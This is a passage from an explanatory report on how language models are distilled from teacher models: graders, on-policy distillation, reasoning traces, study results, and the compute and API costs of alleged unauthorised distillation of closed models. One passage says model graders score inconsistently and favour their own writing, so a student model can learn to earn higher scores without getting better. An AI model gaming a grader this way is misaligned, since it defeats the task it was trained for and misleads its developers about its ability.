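A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks, each of which needs a question and a way to check the answer. A small set of good tasks can be enough. Yang and colleagues used 3,995 questions, each paired with a checker, to train Qwen3's reasoning. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. Having a closed model write a set of that size would take far less traffic than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

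For tasks with no single right answer, the teacher can act as a grader. It can write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each prompt and mark the student's answers against it. The marks then become rewards for reinforcement learning. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and includes clear and engaging writing as a softer criterion. The teacher's judgement shapes what the student learns, even though the student never trains on the teacher's sentences. DeepSeek's alleged grading requests to Claude would fit this use.

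Model graders are popular because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that having a person judge which answer is better costs from one dollar to ten or more, while having a model do it costs less than a cent. He also cites research which found that models grade inconsistently and score their own writing more favourably, so a student model may learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task.

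The teacher can also correct the student's attempts. A developer can send the teacher the student's half-finished solution and ask it to continue, or ask where the reasoning went wrong. This addresses a weakness of training on finished answers.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

A student model trained only on the teacher's answers learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made. The text so far is then unlike any in its training, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

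*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the remedy to earlier research on training machines to imitate experts. A learner that has studied only the expert's own actions can, in the worst case, make errors that grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error. If the expert also shows the learner what to do in situations the learner gets itself into, the error can grow only in proportion to the length. Lambert regards this result as more of an analogy than a proof for language models.

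In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response and the teacher scores every token of it. The feedback for a token is ln *q* − ln *p*, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. In the toy example, the student gets +0.56 if it writes A and −1.10 if it writes C. Training makes tokens with positive feedback more likely and the others less likely. On average over the student's own responses, this minimises the KL divergence with the two models' places reversed, which penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

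Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for an entire attempt, whereas on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this difference, since longer attempts provide more information. But Song and Zheng note that negative feedback on a token doesn't tell the student what to write instead, and that a good token the student almost never tries gets little encouragement.

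Developers therefore tend to train the student on the teacher's answers first, which engineers call off-policy distillation, and move to on-policy distillation afterwards. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a student that trained on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions and then made four attempts at each of 50,000 new prompts. Yang and colleagues followed the same order for Qwen3's smaller models. To measure what the on-policy stage added, they took a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on teacher answers and continued training it in two different ways.

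| Training of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPU-hours added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the share of 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. Both runs started from the off-policy model and neither continued with more off-policy data, so the experiment doesn't compare on-policy with off-policy training for equal computing time. The setup also requires the developer to already have a stronger teacher and access to its logits.

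Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly in *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University. They trained separate specialist teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then tried to combine the three skills in one student. Training on the teachers' answers closed an average of 82% of the gap between student and teachers, while on-policy distillation closed 94%. Most of the difference came from software engineering, where an attempt could run to 50 turns and on-policy distillation closed 95% of the gap, compared with 65% for training on the teachers' answers. In instruction following, the student trained on the teachers' answers did slightly better. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if mistakes build up over long tasks.

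The method is sensitive to how closely the student resembles its teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist teacher with a much larger Qwen3 model, the student's scores stayed flat on one test and fell on another. A variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position collapsed to below 1%. The specialist had started from the same model as the student, so the two wrote in similar ways, while the larger model often gave the student's tokens very low probabilities. Yang and colleagues succeeded with large Qwen3 models as teachers, perhaps because their students had already trained on answers from such teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small student improved at logic puzzles, but it collapsed midway through training and then only partly caught up with its teacher.

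According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 all used on-policy distillation from several specialist models. All three come from companies that American agencies accuse of unauthorised distillation. The technique needs the specialists' token probabilities, which a developer can read from models it holds but can't buy from a closed API. Answers bought from an API could still have helped to train the specialists.

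### On-policy distillation from text alone

Researchers have looked for ways to get similar feedback from a teacher that returns only text. Some have the teacher continue the student's unfinished attempt, while others turn its answers into a rubric for scoring the student. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026), Luo, Mao and colleagues tried letting the student ask the teacher for advice. The student was a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers used only through text.

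The tasks were long and covered five areas, including online shopping, programming and building web pages. During some training attempts, the student could write its own questions to the teacher at any point. One question was whether to arrange a website's products in a regular grid or a staggered layout. The software saved the transcript if the student had consulted the teacher and then completed the task.

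The student then tried the same task again without help. A second copy of the student read the saved transcript and scored each token of the new attempt. Training encouraged the tokens that this copy considered more probable than the student without the transcript did. This turned the teacher's advice into token-by-token feedback without requiring the teacher's logits. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the task results ran at the same time.

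After 6,400 attempts, the researchers tested the student on 640 tasks with no adviser available. They also retrained it with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Version | Average score without an adviser |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.3 |
| Adviser during training, but no distillation from transcripts | 47.5 |
| Best of five earlier text-only methods | 51.2 |
| No adviser; distillation from the student's own successes | 52.1 |
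| Reinforcement learning alone, no adviser | 54.2 |
| Full method, with the adviser's replies taken from a different task | 54.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the advised successes | 55.4 |
| Full method, with the adviser's replies deleted from the transcripts | 56.9 |
| Full method | 59.8 |
| Teacher | 80.7 |

With access to the adviser, the version without distillation scored 62.4, slightly more than the full method. It had learned to use advice and did poorly without it, whereas the full method lost only 1.6 points. Imitating the successful transcripts through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helped less than scoring the student's own attempts, which fits the argument for on-policy training. Replies from the wrong task erased almost all of the advantage over reinforcement learning alone, so the content of the advice mattered too.

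Luo and colleagues emphasise that their method gained 2.46 times as much as the best earlier text-only method. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because all five earlier methods scored below reinforcement learning with no teacher. The teacher added 5.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. The student remained far behind the teacher, especially in programming, where it rose from 27.3 to 36.7 while the teacher scored 78.1. Still, the improvement carried over to two outside tests of computer work, by about five points on each. The team tested only one teacher and small students of up to 9 billion weights.

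Traffic to the teacher was also modest. In the researchers' checks during training, the student called the teacher in at most 55% of the attempts that allowed it, so probably fewer than 3,600 attempts in total involved the teacher.

### What the developer must still supply

The base model has to be capable enough to use the teacher's answers, because a small student can learn only so much from them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the teacher averaged 73.9%, more than twice the best student's score. Song and Zheng describe pretraining research in which better teachers helped a student of fixed size only up to a point, beyond which stronger teachers made it worse. More training for the student shifted that point. The most expensive closed model may therefore not be the best teacher for a weak student.

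The developer also has to decide what to teach the student model and find prompts that get the teacher model to demonstrate it. According to Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook on post-training, Lambert believes people are still essential for setting objectives, creating benchmarks and handling the hardest and most novel problems. A teacher model can write thousands of exercises, but someone has to notice which skills the student lacks and check that the exercises improve them.

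Training on long tasks also requires environments, such as a software project with its tests, or a mock shop where the student can place orders. Ma and colleagues trained their software specialist on about 150,000 attempts at programming tasks, each of which needed a working copy of the project to run in. A teacher's API supplies neither these environments nor the chips on which the student makes its attempts and updates its weights. On-policy methods need more computing than simple imitation because the student has to generate fresh attempts as it learns.

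## Reasoning traces and skills learned by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, largely because a model has to discover good ways to solve problems by trial and error. These methods then appear in its reasoning traces, the step-by-step work it writes out before answering. A distiller who obtains those traces can train a student model on them without repeating the trial and error.

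### How a model finds a way of reasoning

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest public example of the search, because the company gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the company's account of both R1-Zero and the better-known R1. For R1-Zero, the team started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with a short instruction to reason first and then answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer and kept the reasoning inside the required markers.

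Training then compared each attempt with the others on the same question. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, the attempt's advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

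R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. That made about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its working, although nobody had shown it how to check itself.

Learning the skill through this training took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at the two dollars an hour that DeepSeek assumes. That is about twenty times the 5,000 GPU-hours needed to create the examples for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most of which were reasoning traces. Neither total includes pretraining the base model.

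### What a trace adds to an answer

In one of DeepSeek's published training examples, the task is to find the only whole number *n* for which a certain minimum, *S*ₙ, is also a whole number. The answer is 12. A student model that trains on only the question and the answer learns very little about how to solve other problems.

In the trace, the model first treats the sum as the length of a path made of sloping segments. It then switches to calculus and finds that *S*ₙ is the square root of *n*⁴ + 289. It flags this as suspiciously simple and rechecks its steps. Next it turns the condition into a search for two factors of 289, rejects 17 and 17, which would make *n* zero, and gets *n* = 12 from 1 and 289. Finally, it puts 12 into the formula and gets exactly 145. The trace shows how to break up the problem, when to change approach and how to test a result.

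A reasoning trace also gives the student far more to learn from than a final answer does. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a target at every token, and DeepSeek's mathematical examples averaged 6,094 tokens. Each step is also much easier to predict from the steps before it than the final answer would be from the question alone.

A small experiment at New York University Abu Dhabi separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the teacher's other advantages. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, started with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights that answered 62.6% of a set of mathematics test questions correctly. Training it on its own correct solutions to other problems raised its score only to 63.4%, while reinforcement learning on the original model raised it to 74.8%. Training the original model on correct solutions written by the reinforced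 version raised its score to 74.2%.

The teacher and student had the same design and pretraining, and both sets of solutions were correct, so the difference must lie in how the reinforced model reached its answers. Imitation passed on nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning, at least for a small model on one kind of problem.

That difference is hard to see in the text. Kim and colleagues found that the reinforced model's solutions were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" or "alternatively" more often. Such signs of reflection, which became common in R1-Zero's output, are therefore a poor guide to which traces are worth training on.

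### The R1 distillation

DeepSeek used R1's training examples to train six smaller open-weight models, three with general training and three that their developers had tuned further for mathematics or for following instructions. The dataset had 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects such as writing and factual questions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

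The roughly 600,000 reasoning examples came from a version of R1 that had finished its first round of reinforcement learning. The team filtered them by rejection sampling and also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The team then trained the six student models on this material for two or three passes, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without reinforcement learning.

The table gives their scores on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It also includes R1, as well as two closed models that do not write long reasoning traces.

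| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
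| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not public | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

The 32-billion-weight student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME with a twentieth as many weights, though R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. Small students learned competition mathematics much better than science or programming. The smallest beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics, but it scored 16 points below GPT-4o on the science questions and got 16.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against GPT-4o's 32.9%.

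DeepSeek doesn't report what the students scored before distillation, so the table can't show how much each one gained. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the 32-billion-weight student's starting model, scored 16.7% on the 2024 AIME and 84.2% on MATH-500. The test conditions differed, but as a rough baseline these scores suggest that the student gained more than 50 points on the AIME and only about ten on MATH-500. A high MATH-500 score after distillation is therefore weak evidence of how much the teacher contributed.

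DeepSeek also had an advantage as a distiller because it owned the teacher and could read its complete traces. Developers of closed models mostly hide the full reasoning or return a summary of it.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek tested whether a 32-billion-weight model could have learned the same skills by itself. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its distilled student, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

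| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled from R1, no reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it wasn't simply a weak baseline. The gap on the AIME was almost as wide with majority voting, which takes the most common of 64 answers, at 83.3% to 60.0%.

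The result shows that a developer with access to a strong teacher model can save a lot of effort. It doesn't show that distillation is cheaper for the industry as a whole, because somebody had to train R1 first. The 47.0% score came from one run with the methods of early 2025, so it isn't an upper limit for reinforcement learning on a model of this size.

DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on still smaller models mostly failed. A model with 7 billion weights and another with 16 billion made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Yet the students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights learned long reasoning from R1's traces. If a developer has only a small model, a strong teacher may give it skills that the developer's own reinforcement learning would not have produced.

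### Traces from the closed models of 2026

The R1 students learned from an open-weight teacher. An appendix to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences against distillation, reports tests with three closed commercial models as teachers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's open-weight model with 3 billion weights.

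The team tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, such as how far a man drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. MATH contains harder competition problems. The paper's standard training sets have 5,238 problems for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH. To show what the reasoning added, the team trained one version of the student on only the questions and final answers.

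| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, adding reasoning to the training data raised the student's score by about 50 points over training on answers alone. The paper's introduction describes the closed models' outputs as summaries rather than full traces, so shortened reasoning was enough to produce this gain. On MATH, the reasoning added between one and five points, and most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the answers alone.

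The student's score of 0.8% on school arithmetic before training probably reflects both poor arithmetic and trouble with answer format, since base models often fail to give an answer in the form a test requires. Part of what the student learned may have been how to present its answer. Its rise on MATH from 1.0% to 11.3%, with no reasoning to imitate, fits this explanation.

The student was also weak by the standards of 2026. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), a paper about improving models' reasoning during use, reports that the smaller Qwen3.5-2B already scores 91.4% on GSM8K and 88.6% on MATH-500. A developer starting from such a model has little to gain on GSM8K from any teacher. Problems at that level can't show whether traces from a leading closed model would improve a good student on the hardest tasks.

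The same paper gives another reason to doubt that the choice of teacher mattered much. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on full traces from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15.2% on MATH, so it did about as well with this free teacher as with the three commercial ones. The commercial models may have lost their advantage because they returned only summaries, but it is at least as likely that the student had reached the limit of what it could learn from a few thousand examples.

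The experiment shows that answers from current closed models contain usable training material beyond the final results. It provides little evidence of how closely a capable developer could match the teacher model.

### How few traces are enough

Early in 2025 it seemed that a student model might need very few traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a reasoning trace, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The tuned model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems. The untuned model had scored 16.7% in the separate test mentioned above.

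The software also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its working when it was about to stop. The model then continued and often corrected a mistake, which raised its AIME score to 57%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is about two more problems solved.

A set of 1,000 traces is small enough for one person to collect through an API, but the *s1* result depended on a student that was already good at mathematics. He et al. gave a much weaker student, with 1.5 billion weights, preliminary training on 3,000 correct traces. Its average on five mathematics tests rose only from 15.5% to 18.3%, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. The before and after scores aren't quite comparable, because the untrained student had two worked examples in its prompt, but the contrast with *s1* is still large. A few traces can train a strong model to use abilities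 it already has, while a weak model needs far more material, some of which will be too hard for it.

Other researchers built larger datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "data recipes" that produced the dataset of 1.2 million prompts in Lambert's comparison. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with the 57% that *s1* reached with 1,000 examples.

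Researchers now routinely reuse existing collections of reasoning traces. He et al. took their problems from a public set of 540,000, which included solutions that other researchers had generated with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A developer no longer needs to query a closed model for traces on common kinds of mathematics.

### New ability or latent ability

The success of such small datasets suggests that the student could already solve many of the problems and only needed to learn a more reliable method. If so, a closed model's provider may prevent little by withholding traces, because a few examples from any source could be enough to draw out an ability that a freely available base model already has. Withholding them would prevent more if the ability came from the teacher, since the distiller would then need new traces for every new skill.

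Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A high pass@256 therefore shows that the model can produce correct solutions, even if it seldom does.

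The average score and pass@*k* can move in opposite directions. For example, before training, a model might solve the easier of two test problems 20% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After training, the rates might be 80% and 0%. Its average score would rise from 10.5% to 40%, but its pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%, because within 256 tries the trained model almost always solves the easier problem but never solves the harder one.

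Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

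Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that distillation, by contrast, could bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and extend the range of problems the student could solve.

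Kim and colleagues accept the finding but dispute the reason. They trained a student on a teacher's solutions, using only problems the student could already solve at least occasionally. The student became more accurate but could not solve a wider range of problems. The public model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 improved in both respects. Kim and colleagues infer that a teacher extends a student's range by supplying knowledge the student lacked, and that better reasoning habits alone only make the student more reliable.

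However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. DeepSeek's model had trained on some 800,000 examples across many subjects, so it also differed from their student in the quantity and variety of its training. The claim about reinforcement learning is also unsettled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

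The distinction matters less for proliferation than it may seem. A model that finds the right solution once in a hundred tries is useful only to someone who can recognise that solution. Programmers can run tests, but people with no way to check an answer need a model that is usually right the first time. Training that makes a latent ability reliable gives these people a capability they lacked.

### What traces do not replace

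R1-Zero shows that a developer with a strong base model, checkable problems and enough computing power can do without a teacher's traces. The base model may, however, have picked up reasoning from its pretraining text, which DeepSeek acknowledges included a good deal of mathematical and programming material with worked reasoning. To address this, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without traces from reasoning models, though a small model doesn't get very far.

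R1 combined the two approaches. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a step called a cold start. That version scored 59.0% on the AIME, far above the base model's 15.6% but well below R1-Zero. A round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought the finished R1 to 79.8%. The cold start also made the model much better at following instructions, which R1-Zero did poorly.

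Training on traces first helps because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If traces raise the success rate to one in ten, the chance is about 81%. The model can then learn from problems it would otherwise rarely solve.

The developers of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 likewise trained on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Others have started with a model that was already distilled. DeepCoder-14B's developers built it by applying RLVR to one of the R1 distillations, and Yue and colleagues describe it as the strongest open model of its kind at the time. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its own six students but expected that it would improve them substantially.

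*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, cites Lambert's view that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The essay concludes that companies with less computing power would still have to run that training themselves, however many traces they bought.

Traces also cover only the kinds of work the teacher was doing when it wrote them. DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on a standard test of software repairs, compared with 42.0% for the earlier V3. Nearly all of the 800,000 examples were a single question and a single response. A student could learn from them how to work through a competition problem, but not how to spend hours on a program,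 running it, reading the errors and trying again.

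## How much capability the channel transfers

In 2023, distillation seemed to transfer very little capability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained imitations of ChatGPT and found that they had picked up its style but hardly any of its knowledge. Training on a teacher model's answers has since produced much larger gains, mostly on particular kinds of task. There are still only rough estimates of how much distillation adds to a complete general-purpose model.

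### Style without knowledge

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. They collected most of this data for free, because users had already posted tens of thousands of conversations online. The results looked impressive at first. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

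On standard tests, however, more imitation data brought little or no improvement in factual knowledge, programming or exam questions, and sometimes lowered scores. The style still grew closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question did so 83% of the time. In one example, an imitation explained a machine-learning method with the same kind of confident overview and list of differences as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. The crowd workers had evidently given high ratings for presentation.

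In a narrower experiment in the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training the models on these instead worked much better.

| Training data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |
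| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

The targeted data closed nearly two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while the broad conversations widened it. Some of the difference probably comes from format, since answers on the test should be only a few words long and training on the conversations made the models write at length. But the result supports the paper's view that copying a specific skill is more feasible than copying a model's whole range, which did not succeed.

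Gudibande and colleagues blamed the 2023 result on weak open base models. They argued that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows, and that a group with an equally good base model could easily imitate a rival's behaviour. They also warned that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher in reinforcement learning. Developers now start from much stronger base models, discard wrong answers and train on reasoning as well as conversation. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the size of the largest set used at Berkeley. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-equipped developer can achieve today.

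### Agent skills from a closed teacher

A more recent experiment, *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026), used a current closed model to teach long tasks, which R1's traces didn't cover. It took two open-weight Qwen3 models that could already reason well about single questions and trained them on recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna doing such tasks. OpenAI hides Luna's full reasoning, so each training example contained only the API's summary of it and the action Luna then took. The Qwen3 models' reasoning was switched off during training and back on for the tests, where they reasoned in their own way but acted more like Luna.

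One test, AppWorld, measures how well a model carries out errands in everyday apps. The other, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well it fixes 500 reported faults in real software projects.

| Model | AppWorld before | AppWorld after | SWE-bench before | SWE-bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 7.3% | 48.2% | 2.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 11.5% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
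| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | – | 89.3% | – | 88.2% |

The smaller student closed half of its gap to Luna on AppWorld but less than a third of the gap on the software test. It was also less dependable than you would expect from its average score. AppWorld groups related errands into scenarios, and the student completed every errand in 31% of them, compared with 82% for Luna.

These gains required little traffic. The AppWorld students trained on 270 recordings with about 4,200 steps in all. For the software test, the team recorded 4,000 attempts and kept the 2,970 that succeeded. None of the training projects appeared in the test, so the students had learned something about repairing unfamiliar software. But the team trained a separate student for each test, so the experiment didn't test whether skill with apps also helps with programming. When the team used an open-weight teacher for AppWorld,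 the smaller student learned the new kind of work without becoming more capable in general. Its score on a mathematics competition went from 74.7% to 73.3%, and its score on a broad set of exam questions went from 73.0% to 73.8%.

Comparing the two teachers also gives an estimate of how much the closed one added. With the same number of AppWorld recordings and the same training method, the smaller student scored 34.5% when taught by the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B and 48.2% when taught by the closed Luna. The larger student scored 29.8% and 59.1%. A developer who lost access to Luna would probably lose less than these differences, because Qwen3.6-27B is a medium-sized model that completed only 60.7% of the errands itself, and the developer could switch to a stronger open-weight teacher.

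### Epoch's estimate of the saving

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI tried to estimate something that gains on single tests don't show: how much distillation helps a company build a general-purpose model with far less compute than its rivals. According to the essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed several times over, but probably not by the factor of ten required to make up for such a disadvantage.

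Suppose a developer needs compute *C* to reach some level of ability without distillation, and *C*/*m* with it. Distillation then reduces the compute needed by a factor of *m*. If *m* is 3, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can use distillation to do as well as one with three-tenths could without it. Leading companies also distil their own models, so distillation narrows the gap between them and a follower only to the extent that the follower benefits more.

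Epoch draws on three kinds of evidence. The first compares the R1 students' scores with those of ordinary models that had used more pretraining compute. The students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with similar scores on GPQA Diamond, and "multiple orders of magnitude" less (at least a hundred times) on MATH. Epoch regards such a large difference between the two tests as a reason not to rely on either.

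A note in the essay says these students learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text, which is what an API distiller would do. The example is therefore more relevant to closed models than Epoch supposed, although DeepSeek did have R1's complete reasoning.

The essay's next example is Olmo 3, which Epoch says outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because distillation was only one part of the method, Epoch treats six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Ettinger and colleagues make a more modest claim, that Olmo 3 was "narrowing the gap" to models such as Qwen3-32B. In their results, the improved Olmo 3.1 leads Qwen3-32B on seven of 16 tests. It is well ahead at following precise instructions but about ten points behind on GPQA. They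 also attribute the greater knowledge of Qwen's smaller models to distillation from Qwen's largest. The sixfold difference in tokens is thus between models that aren't equally good, and at the smaller size both were trained with distillation.

Finally, Epoch considers OpenAI's "mini" models, whose speed suggests that they are several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Yet the Berkeley imitations also did well in such votes, and Epoch notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. OpenAI could also use the larger models' internals, which an outside distiller can't access.

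The three examples measure different things. The Olmo comparison is in training tokens and the mini-model comparison is in weights, and neither converts directly into total compute. Epoch calls the evidence "patchy" and holds its conclusion weakly. It adds that a small student model has limited capacity, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks, and leading companies could keep their best models to themselves.

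### What the answers cost

Distillation doesn't need much data by the standards of pretraining. Epoch puts the R1 set at about 4 billion tokens. For MiniMax's alleged use of Claude it guesses 100 billion, from at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the cost is:

cost = (number of tokens / 1,000,000) × $20

| Data | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
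|---|---|---|
| A set like the one that distilled R1 | 4 billion | $80,000 |
| A set the size of Olmo 3's SFT data | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| Epoch's guess for MiniMax | 100 billion | $2 million |
| Lambert's range for MiniMax and Moonshot together | 150–400 billion | $3–8 million |

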